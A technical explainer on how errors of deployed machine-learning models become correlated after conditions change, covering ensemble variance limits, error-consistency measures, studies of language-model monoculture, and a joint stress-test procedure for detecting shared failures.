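# Correlated errors in deployed machine-learning models after conditions change, and how to detect them early

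## Why errors that cancel in stable conditions can add up after a change

A machine-learning model is a rule, fitted to past examples, that turns inputs into a prediction. It is deployed once an organisation acts on its predictions, for instance by approving loans or ordering stock. All deployed models make errors, which organisations tolerate partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. For example, if one order is too high and the next is too low, the warehouse ends the month with about the right amount of stock. Correlated errors tend to go in the same direction, so they don't offset each other. They are especially dangerous after conditions change, when a system that was accurate on average for years can err in one direction across thousands of cases.

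Instacart, a North American grocery delivery company, describes an everyday system of this kind on its blog. Customers order from local stores through an app, and a hired shopper collects the goods. For millions of items in more than 80,000 retail locations, a model estimates how likely the shopper is to find the item on the shelf. The app offers the item only if the estimate is above a threshold. The outcome, which machine-learning papers call the label, becomes known when the shopper finds the item or fails to.

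The signed error is the predicted value minus the actual value, so a positive error means the prediction was too high. Suppose the model gives each of ten items a 0.9 chance of being found, where "found" counts as 1 and "missing" as 0. If the shopper finds nine, the errors are −0.1 nine times and +0.9 once. They sum to zero, so the predicted total is exactly right even though every individual prediction was off. Now suppose shelves start emptying faster, the estimates stay at 0.9, and the shopper finds only six. The errors sum to +3.0, which means the model predicted three more items than the shopper found.

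Something like this happened at Instacart in 2020. Fortune (2020) reported that from mid-March, accuracy fell from 93% to 61% for a metric the company used to evaluate how many items shoppers found. Instacart said that the gap between predicted and actual availability widened and that cancellations for out-of-stock items spiked.

### Where the cancelling happens

Some organisations run several models on the same question and average the answers. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of work on this practice, explains that averaging helps most when the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth. It adds that this is rare because forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods.

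Averaging models cancels their errors only when some predict too high and others too low. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested eleven models of national electricity demand for the French power company EDF. At the start of France's first lockdown, all eleven tended to predict too much demand. The average error of EDF's standard type of model, which adds up smooth curves for temperature, time of year and similar inputs, rose from 1.39% in the six months before the lockdown began to 4.83% in the first month after. A weighted average of the eleven models had an error of 3.01%, worse than the best single model's 2.73%.

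The researchers then added a twelfth forecast that treated every day as a Saturday. It was the least accurate individual forecast, with an error of 6.09%, but it predicted too little demand, and including it cut the average's error to 2.54%. From mid-April, when the other models had adapted better, it made the average very slightly worse. Choosing models by past accuracy would have excluded it, because its error before the lockdown was 8.33%.

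When a single model makes many separate decisions, its errors can also partly cancel on average. Lenders rely on this, and so did Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that used model estimates in pricing homes. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) gives the calculation for farms that all take fertiliser advice from one model. Each farm's error is the sum of a part shared by all the farms and a part specific to that farm. When the errors are averaged over n farms, the farm-specific contribution to the squared error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the shared contribution stays the same.

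Belgaid's central scenario has 10,000 farms and assumes that a quarter of the squared error is common to all of them. The average error across all farms is then half as large as a typical error on one farm. With no common part, it would be a hundredth as large. The quarter is illustrative, since the true share cannot be identified from the benchmark data, but even with a 1% share the average error would be about a tenth of a single farm's, ten times what it would be with no common part.

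Errors can also cancel between successive steps of one process. Suppose a demand model predicts 50 crates too many, and someone has tuned the ordering step against past results to subtract 50, so the orders are right. If conditions change and the model then predicts 50 too few, the store is short by 100. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes how such offsetting errors can form without anyone planning them. A model trained on a miscalibrated input learns to compensate for it, and when another team quietly corrects the input, the model's predictions go wrong.

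In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) construct a two-dimensional toy example of a related case, in which two models feed a third. The two make opposite errors, and the third uses this pattern to classify everything correctly. If one of the two is replaced with a flawless version and the third is retrained, the system gets worse. In the car and pedestrian detection system they tested, improving one model also hurt the others, but they attribute the damage to causes other than cancelling errors.

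### Two ways conditions can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* distinguishes several types, two of which matter most here.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The chapter's example is a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. For Instacart, it would be customers switching from fresh herbs to flour and tinned beans. Under concept shift, the relation itself changes, so the same input now goes with a different outcome. A regime change is a lasting concept shift. The chapter's example of concept shift is that the same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States. For Instacart, it would be the same flour, in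 the same store and with the same sales history, now being out of stock.

Errors can stop cancelling when the mix of cases changes or when concept shift occurs. Suppose a model predicts 2 too high on half its cases and 2 too low on the other half, so its average error is zero. If the mix changes to 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the average error becomes +1.6, although no individual prediction has become less accurate. Concept shift changes the individual errors. If demand drops by 15 everywhere and the predictions stay the same, every signed error rises by 15.

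Concept shift is also harder to notice. In the chapter's extreme case, all the labels flip while the inputs look the same, so monitoring the inputs would not reveal the change. Real changes usually combine different kinds of shift. In 2020, for example, Instacart had a surge in demand and unstable stock on store shelves in the same weeks.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Take M equally accurate models. Each one's error has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, a number that measures how closely they move together (1 for an identical pattern, 0 for unrelated errors). The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and all the covariances. Here there are M variances of σ² each, and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average error:

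[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

As M grows, the term (1 − ρ)/M goes to zero and the variance approaches ρσ². For any positive ρ, adding more models of the same sort never gets the variance below this floor. The formula appears in the textbook chapter *Random Forests*. Random forests average many decision trees and are designed to lower ρ without raising σ² too much. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) proves an exact version of the formula for such forests and shows that the floor is strictly above zero under minimal conditions.

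The table below shows the results for ten models and σ = 10. The last column adds a shared bias of 8, meaning that every model predicts 8 too high on average.

| Error correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the average error, ten models | The same with unlimited models | Root-mean-square error, ten models, shared bias of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| 0.6 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 11.3 |

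At ρ = 0.6, the variance is 100 × (0.6 + 0.04) = 64, so the standard deviation is 8.0. Going from ten models to a thousand would reduce it only to about 7.75. Even at a correlation of 0.1, averaging an unlimited number of models does no better than averaging ten independent ones.

The correlation ρ can also change. If a firm measured ρ at 0.1 in stable years and planned for a typical error of 4.4, the typical error will rise to 8.0 if a change pushes ρ to 0.6. That figure assumes σ stays the same, but σ will probably rise too.

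The root-mean-square error in the last column is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance, so in the bottom row it is √(64 + 64) ≈ 11.3. *DICE* (2021), a paper on making averaged neural networks more diverse, gives the general form of this sum: the squared error of an average of M models equals the squared average bias, which does not depend on M, plus 1/M times the average variance, plus (1 − 1/M) times the average covariance. In the bottom row, that is 64 + 10 + 54 = 128.

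Correlation and shared bias are different, though both can make models err in the same direction. Correlation is calculated after subtracting each model's average error, so a constant bias of 8 doesn't change ρ. Ten models can have unrelated errors and still all predict 8 too high on average, as in the top row, where nearly all of the 8.6 is bias. They can also have strongly correlated errors and no bias. In that case, the errors roughly cancel over a year, but on a bad day most of the models miss in the same direction.

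Stable bias and correlated error also need different remedies. Subtracting a stable bias, once it has been measured, would bring 11.3 back down to 8.0. The sign of a correlated error changes from case to case, so it can't be subtracted in advance, and the remedy is to find models that err differently. Careful studies therefore report the two separately. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) does this for three language models and finds both.

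Each model's error can be written as b + z + u, where b is the bias all the models share, z is a common shock that varies from case to case, and u is the model's individual error. Averaging the models' predictions shrinks u but leaves the shared error, b + z. Shortly after a regime change, b and z are hard to tell apart. If the change pushes every prediction 15 too high, the error can look like an unlucky z for the first few days, and it becomes clear that b has changed only when the error persists.

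### Where shared error comes from

Shared training data is the most obvious source of correlated errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) fitted several types of model to the same Californian house-price data and found that every pair had positively correlated errors, with some correlations above 0.7. (They define error as outcome minus prediction, the reverse of the convention here, but reversing the sign of both errors doesn't change their correlation.) Giving each model its own data may not remove the correlation. O'Connell shows that trees in a forest stay correlated even when no two share any observations, because they learn similar rules.

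A shared supplier or base model is another source of correlated errors. Many firms now take a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that someone else trained, and adapt it to their own task. Li and colleagues adapted a series of foundation models to several image datasets and found that error rates on those datasets tended to rise and fall together as they changed the foundation model. This correlation between overall error rates is weaker evidence than errors on the same cases would be. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individuals, but that training often fails to produce this variety unless someone aims for it.

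*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that using one algorithm throughout a field such as hiring or lending is less problematic than its critics suppose. Belgaid's figures give this view some support. Spreading farms evenly over the three best models raised the average prediction risk by 23% to 99%, depending on the crop, and diversifying brought no material gain once the models' common errors had a correlation of 0.95 or more.

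Models that have nothing else in common can fail together if they read the same live input. Sculley and colleagues imagine a product database that carries both old and new product numbers, with a model still relying on the old ones for some items. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. Every model that reads that field goes wrong on the same day, regardless of who built it.

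Correlated errors are hardest to eliminate by spending money when they come from a shared assumption about the world. Obst and colleagues point out that models trained on historical data all assume that future behaviour will resemble past behaviour, and in March 2020 that assumption failed for all of them at once. *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021) found that the average error of forecasts by Terna, Italy's grid operator, roughly quadrupled during the pandemic. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on supply-chain forecasting, describes a large grocery chain whose toilet paper forecasts missed demand by orders of magnitude in the same months. The software raised no errors and kept issuing forecasts with unchanged confidence.

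Finally, decisions based on a model can change the data it later receives. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a lender that notices applicants in Oxford shoes repay and those in trainers default, and starts lending by footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords without being any more creditworthy, so the predictions are too optimistic across the whole loan book. Decisions can also change the data another organisation's model receives. Sculley and colleagues describe two investment companies with separate stock-market models, where a bug in one model changes that firm's trading, which moves the prices the other firm's model uses.

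## Measuring how often models make the same errors

An organisation cannot work out how often its models fail together from the accuracy of each one. Two models that are each right 90% of the time may be wrong on completely different cases or on exactly the same ones. To find out, the organisation has to run both models on the same cases and compare their errors one by one.

### Numerical predictions

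If the models predict numbers, such as demand or prices, each model's signed errors are its predictions minus the outcomes. The error correlation, which is the ρ in the variance formula, is calculated by subtracting each model's average error from its errors, multiplying the two models' results case by case, averaging the products, and dividing by the product of the two standard deviations. Suppose that over four days one demand model has errors of +6, −2, +4 and −8, and another has +3, +1, +2 and −6. Both sets of errors average zero, the products average 18, and the standard deviations are about 5.5 and 3.5, so the correlation is about 0.93. Four days are far too few for a real estimate.

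Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this measure to 20 language models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers treated their own ratings as correct. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings. If a person gives a résumé an odd score, this shifts every model's error by the same amount, which raises the correlation even if the models have nothing in common.

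The same problem affects Spiro's study of forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The error was the probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro contrasts this with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported for human forecasters.

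However, each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the outcome, and the outcome (0 or 1) is the same for every model. If two forecasters knew nothing and guessed around 50%, each with independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors on events that happen half the time would have a correlation of 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models share biases, although averaging them still won't remove the error they have in common. Spiro's other figures are better evidence. All three models leaned towards yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. The Metaculus crowd's mean squared error was 0.084, about half the best model's 0.161, so much of the models' error was predictable, although the crowd could keep updating as news came in.

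To check whether its two models share errors because the outcomes were unpredictable, a company can correlate one model's errors with those of a naive forecast, such as last week's value. If that correlation is nearly as high as the one between the two models, most of the shared error probably comes from unpredictable outcomes.

### Classifications

Suppose two fraud models each misclassify 100 of the same 1,000 transactions. The table shows two ways this can happen.

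| Of 1,000 cases | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 (1%) | 50 (5%) |
| Only the first wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Only the second wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Both right | 810 | 850 |

Each model is 90% accurate in both columns, but the joint failure rate is five times as high when their errors overlap. A second model used to catch the first one's errors would catch 90 of them in the column with the lower joint failure rate and 50 in the other.

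For error rates p₁ and p₂, the joint failure rate is

p₁p₂ + φ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where φ is the ordinary correlation between two columns that contain 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. For the overlapping errors, φ is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.44.

With more than two models, the measure is how often all of them are wrong on the same case, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* calls the conjunctive error. Three models with independent errors and 10% error rates would all be wrong on about one case in 1,000. The paper gives an example in which this happens much more often to a small group of qualified applicants. The shared training data contain nobody from the group, so every model may reject them. The overall rate can then be low even though the same few people are turned down everywhere, so it is worth calculating the rate separately for each group of customers.

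When only two answers are possible, two models that are both wrong must agree. With more possible answers, they can be wrong in different ways, which makes it harder for an error to win a majority vote. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore splits shared wrong answers into two factors: the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, and the chance that they give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. With the overlapping errors in the table, at least one model is wrong on 150 cases and both are wrong on 50, so the first factor is one third. If they give the same wrong answer on 30 of those 50, the second factor is 0.6, and the product is 0.2.

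Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of cases, whereas two with 50% accuracy are on only 50%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how far agreement exceeds this chance level. Their measure, error consistency, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

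For the overlapping errors, κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44 again. Klein, Meven and colleagues proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) that, for equally accurate models, κ can be read as a rate of copying. A value of 0.44 is what would result if the second model copied the first one's result on 44% of cases and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

That interpretation fails when the models' accuracies differ. Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of cases and another on 20%. Even if the second makes every error the first makes, κ is only 0.35. Someone who looked only at κ might call this moderate overlap, although the second model catches none of the first's errors. Reports should therefore always give the joint failure rate alongside κ.

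Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected this with a measure called CAPA. It keeps the formula for κ but calculates observed agreement as the chance that two models' answers match when each is drawn at random from the probabilities its model assigns. Expected agreement is the same chance for two hypothetical independent models that give the right answer the same average probability as the real ones and spread the rest evenly over the wrong answers.

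*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts the average φ for a panel of k models into an equivalent number of independent models, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ). Kohli had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average φ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

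*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling e-commerce data, reports a similar result for 21 combinations of model and prompt, which together provided about 2.6 effective votes. The errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so trying another family added more than trying another prompt. The panel still beat each of its members. In Kohli's panel, the best single model roughly matched the full panel on one dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two others. A low number of effective votes is therefore not enough to tell whether combining models is worthwhile.

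### What makes errors more alike

The largest comparison is by Kim and colleagues, who studied over 350 language models in total. On HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where 349 models answered questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

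On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. Pairs of more accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A firm that buys from two suppliers to get independent opinions should therefore test how often their models make the same errors.

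Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Joint failures can become less frequent as models improve, even if their errors become more correlated. Suppose each model's error rate falls from 20% to 5% while φ rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The joint failure rate falls from 8.8% to 3.1%, but the second model now catches only 38% of the first one's errors, down from 56%.

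The kinds of models businesses ordinarily use can make similar errors even when their algorithms or inputs differ. On the Californian house prices that Li and colleagues used, random forests, boosted trees and models made of smooth curves had strongly correlated errors, while the errors of two neural networks resembled each other and those of linear regression. Withholding an input makes models' errors differ only if the input is important. Li and colleagues trained eight boosted-tree models, each without one of the inputs. The models without the age of the housing, the number of rooms, the population or the number of households still made very similar errors, because they all kept location and income, which provided most of the predictive power.

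The finding about shared base models held for text as well as images, but not equally for every task. Error rates on two financial-news datasets and one emotion dataset moved together, while error rates on a dataset for sorting news by topic followed them less closely. The effect of a shared base model may therefore depend on how similar the tasks are.

Tieman and Markou tested whether they could predict shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much more space a compression program saves when it compresses two models' responses together instead of separately. It saves more when the responses share patterns. They then subtracted the savings for the same text with its characters scrambled, which leaves similarity in how the responses are ordered and structured. They also tested whether models that differed more on this measure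 shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated families of benchmarks.

Greater diversity was modestly associated with fewer shared wrong answers. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed, the average rank correlation between diversity and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmark families, but clearly different from zero on only four. Using two better measures of meaning weakened the average correlation to −0.128 and −0.106.

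The practical gain was larger than those correlations might suggest. Tieman and Markou compared the 200 most diverse of all 501,942 possible five-model groups with equally accurate groups. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from the comparison groups. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups mostly answered fewer questions.

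### Shared difficulty and the choice of baseline

All these measures compare the models with hypothetical independent ones, and researchers disagree about what those should be like. In the table's example of overlapping errors, both models fail on 5% of cases. The same numbers would arise if 800 of the 1,000 transactions were so easy that neither model got them wrong, and the other 200 were so ambiguous that each model was right half the time by luck. Each model would then be wrong on 100 cases, and by chance both would be wrong on a quarter of the ambiguous ones, or 50. The models would have nothing in common except that they face the same hard cases.

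Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that much of the evidence for excessive agreement depends on ignoring differences in question difficulty. They reanalysed both leaderboards from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on. Their method, from educational testing, estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and uses these to predict the chance of a correct answer. They then measured how the differences between predicted and actual results correlated across models. These correlations were strongly positive when the method left out question difficulty, but including it shrank them substantially and made some slightly negative.

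However, a model of difficulty can hide real correlation. Jo and colleagues proved that, for any pattern of joint errors, some sufficiently flexible baseline makes the models look independent. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed unrelated, because any question they all got wrong simply counted as hard. The correlation appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The same thing happened with random forests that predicted people's incomes. A firm that estimates difficulty from its own three similar models could therefore mistake their shared errors for hard questions and wrongly conclude that the models are independent.

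Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models on HELM were independent or too similar for the method to detect their dependence. The models on Hugging Face, which has a wider range of developers, formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to who built the models than to what they were good at. The researchers concluded that some dependence remained among the Hugging Face models.

Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty does not explain their trend. Kohli's test is more convincing because he measured difficulty independently of the models, by how much the 100 people disagreed about each item. He compared the panel's 72% accuracy with the roughly 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates on easy, medium and hard items. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of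 three. However, items that are easy for people can be hard for language models in general, and his method would count the resulting shared errors as dependence. The evidence suggests that difficulty explains part of the overlap, but there is no agreed figure.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter to an organisation that wants to know its exposure, because shared difficulty causes joint failures whatever it is called. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked this out at NASA for safety-critical software that several teams write separately, so that if one version fails another may still work. Let θ be the chance that a version fails on a particular input. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability θ². The joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. In the fraud example, θ is 0.5 on a fifth of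 the cases and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 0.1 and its variance is 0.04, so the joint failure rate is 0.01 + 0.04, or 5%.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* concludes that redundancy falls further short of expectations the more difficulty varies from case to case, and that this variance is hard to estimate in practice. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that supports the theory. In it, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote the same program without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

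The right remedy depends on why two models fail together. If they learned from the same incomplete data, a model built from other data may help. If the available inputs are too ambiguous for any model, a third model will fail on the same cases, and the organisation needs new information or human review. The raw joint failure rate is the right number for estimating losses, while the rate adjusted for case difficulty helps in choosing a remedy.

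### A procedure for an organisation's own models

The first step is to run every model on the same cases, which none of them saw in training, and store each prediction with the eventual outcome. The outcomes should not come from another model. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Grading this way therefore misses the shared errors that the measurement is meant to count.

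The next step is for people to check the cases that every model apparently got wrong, because the recorded answer may be wrong instead. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports seven questions in *MMLU-Pro*, a set of over 12,000 test questions, on which at least 36 of 37 language models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. A company's records of fraud or stock also contain mistakes, and each mistake can look like an error the models share.

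The next step is to calculate the measures. For numerical predictions, these are each model's average signed error and the correlation between the errors of each pair of models. For classifiers, the two-by-two table for each pair gives the joint failure rate and κ. If there are more than two possible answers, another measure is how often the two models agree when both are wrong. The last measure is how often all the models are wrong at once.

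The precision of a joint failure rate depends mainly on the number of joint errors, which can be very small even when there are many cases. The ranges below assume that cases are independent.

| Joint errors found | Approximate 95% range for the expected number | Cases needed at a 1% joint failure rate | Cases needed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 to 18 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 30 | 20 to 43 | 3,000 | 600 |
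| 100 | 81 to 122 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Ten joint errors are enough to distinguish a joint error rate of 1% from 5%, but not from 1.5%. About 30 give a usable rough estimate of the rate, and about 100 give an estimate to within roughly 20%. Finding no joint errors in 1,000 cases is still compatible with a rate of 0.3%. Estimating the correlation between numerical errors takes fewer cases. With 100 cases, a measured correlation of 0.1 has a range from about −0.1 to 0.3, so it can be distinguished from 0.6.

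Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty range for κ. This means drawing cases at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, keeping both models' results for each case together, and recalculating κ. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the κ values give the range. In their simulations, the range was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. It was wider for very accurate models, whose κ also tended to be too low in small samples. If many cases come from the same day or store, drawing individual cases makes the range too narrow, so it is better to draw whole days or stores.

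An analyst can estimate how much of the overlap comes from difficulty by first sorting the cases into a few levels, using something other than the models' own errors, such as disagreement among human reviewers. The analyst then shuffles each model's errors at random among the cases within each level and recalculates φ. This keeps the error rates and the effect of the chosen difficulty levels but breaks any other link between the models. When Kohli did this, the average φ fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable baselines and investigating any differences in the results.

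A final check is to compare the combined system with its best member, chosen using separate cases. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that a vote among strong models can be very reliable even if they all fail together, in which case the extra models add cost but little reliability. Monthly results are useful alongside the overall figure because a yearly average can hide a week in which every model was wrong about the same thing.

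## Testing whether models fail together when conditions change

The correlation between models' errors depends on the conditions in which the errors occurred. If those conditions were stable, the correlation may be low only because no change was large enough to affect all the models at once.

Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shock that affects every model and an individual error with a standard deviation of 10. In calm years the shock has a standard deviation of 3.3, so the correlation between two models' errors is 3.3²/(3.3² + 10²), or about 0.1. If the shock's standard deviation then rises to 12 while the models stay the same, the correlation becomes 144/244, or about 0.6, and the typical error of an average of ten models rises from 4.6 to 12.4.

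*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) uses a model of this form for two automated traders that follow the same public news. The paper defines a drawdown as any period with a negative return. In calm conditions, the traders' returns have a correlation of 0.21, and both have a drawdown in the same period 39.2% of the time. Under stress, the correlation is 0.81, and both have a drawdown in the same period 79.3% of the time.

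Aldridge and Krawciw assumed these percentages, then solved for the parameters that would produce them. They also raised each trader's own drawdown risk from 60% to 85%, which accounts for most of the increase in joint drawdowns. Two unrelated traders would have drawdowns together 36% of the time at the lower risk and 72% at the higher. In the same model, raising only the correlation increases the chance of a joint drawdown from 39% to about 50%, while raising only the individual risks increases it to about 74%. A rise in joint failure is therefore hard to interpret without the individual failure rates.

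### Models that differ only on familiar cases

Models can also disagree on ordinary cases and agree on unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. Where the training data have a gap, many rules fit equally well, so the data don't determine what a model will predict there. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, using groups of small neural networks on five public datasets. In one version, they split each dataset at random into training and test cases. In the other, they trained on the half of the cases closest to the centre of the data and tested on the rest, which imitates a covariate shift.

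Some of the training methods the researchers compared encourage models to disagree on the training data. With one of these, negative correlation learning, the average correlation between models' errors on an electricity dataset was 0.4 after the random split and 0.9 after the shifted one. With another, amended cross-entropy, the correlation on the Ionosphere dataset fell from 0.8 to 0.3. Results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers trained new models for each split, so the shift may not explain all of the difference. Still, the correlation on familiar cases was a poor guide to the correlation on unfamiliar ones.

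The researchers concluded that groups trained this way often perform poorly under mild drift, but their results were mixed. On two of the five datasets, both methods ranked the shifted cases less accurately on average than networks that differed only in their random starting values, but on Ionosphere both did better.

Their remedy was to train the models so that a small change to the inputs that changes one model's prediction does not change the others'. This helped a great deal on the Ionosphere dataset but hardly at all on two others. It was the best method for predicting deaths in intensive care with 1,000 training records, but it gave no advantage with the full set of about a million, probably because more data leave fewer gaps for models to fill in the same way.

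The idea also lets an analyst check two models without outcomes, by putting the inputs on a common scale, adding small random amounts to them, and correlating the resulting changes in the models' predictions. For groups trained by the other methods, a closely related measure was often similar to the error correlation. Models built from decision trees need larger random amounts because their predictions change in steps.

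Later researchers have looked for diversity that carries over to other tasks. For example, Tieman and Markou tested a compression measure on ten unrelated benchmark families and found a modest association with shared wrong answers. For larger groups of models, they count how often all members give the same wrong answer when all are wrong, and compare this with wrong answers drawn from models outside the group. This keeps a group from looking diverse merely because it is accurate. However, a measure that predicts shared errors across benchmarks may still miss those that occur when an input breaks, so it is safer to test the models with deliberately broken inputs.

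### The joint stress test

A joint stress test measures how often models fail together under changes that an organisation makes deliberately. A good way to list plausible changes is to ask how each thing the models have in common, such as inputs, suppliers and assumptions, could go wrong.

| Change | How to imitate it | Can it affect one model alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Different customers or products arrive | Resample stored cases in new proportions | No, if all the models handle the same cases |
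| The same inputs lead to different outcomes | Replay a past episode, or alter the stored outcomes | No |
| An input field breaks | Blank it, freeze it at an old value or shift it | Yes |
| A document or news source is wrong | Insert false statements into the text that the models read | Yes |
| A supplier updates its model | Substitute another version | Yes |

Altering recorded outcomes builds a shared error into the test. If an analyst subtracts 15 from every recorded level of demand, every signed error (prediction minus outcome) rises by 15. The result helps the company estimate how much stock it would be left with, but it isn't evidence that such a change is likely. Replaying a real episode is more informative, provided that the models were trained only on earlier data.

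For changes that can affect one model alone, the test needs three runs on the same cases. In the clean run, every model receives the unchanged cases. In the shared run, every model receives the same faulty version of each case. In the separate run, each model receives a version drawn independently from the same pool of faults. Using one pool keeps the faults equally severe on average, so a difference between the shared and separate runs comes from the models receiving the same fault. The pool should be large enough that models rarely draw the same fault by chance.

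Here is what a company might find with three fraud models and 1,000 transactions:

| Run | Average error rate | Transactions on which all three models are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10% | 10 |
| Separate faults | 20% | 25 |
| Shared faults | 20% | 90 |

The faults double the average error rate whether or not the models share them, so the company couldn't tell shared faults from separate ones by average error alone. Sharing the faults more than triples the number of transactions that all three models get wrong, and no method of voting or choosing among their answers can correct those. If the company compared only the clean run with the shared-fault run, it couldn't tell how much of the damage came from the faults themselves and how much from the models sharing them.

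The same comparison works for numerical predictions, using the average size of each model's error and the signed error of the combined forecast.

The company should decide what counts as a failure before it runs the test. It should repeat each change at several strengths, since a mild fault may leave enough information for most models to predict correctly, while a severe one causes all of them to fail. When it bootstraps the results, it should keep each case's three runs together.

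Finally, the test should include whatever the organisation does with the predictions. If three models are all wrong by 2%, the errors may be harmless when an order is rounded to the nearest pallet, but very harmful when they push thousands of applicants below a threshold.

### When language models receive the same fault

Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026) used this design to test eight routes in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*. A route is one model accessed through one provider. The tasks involved arithmetic, constraints, extracting information and calling software tools. In the faulty runs, each task contained a corruption. A route succeeded only if it flagged the corruption, located it, supplied the correct replacement in a set format and returned a final answer.

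| Result on 1,677 tasks | Separate corruptions | Same corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate of a route | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| Tasks on which at least four routes failed | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| Tasks on which all eight failed | 4.6% | 7.0% |

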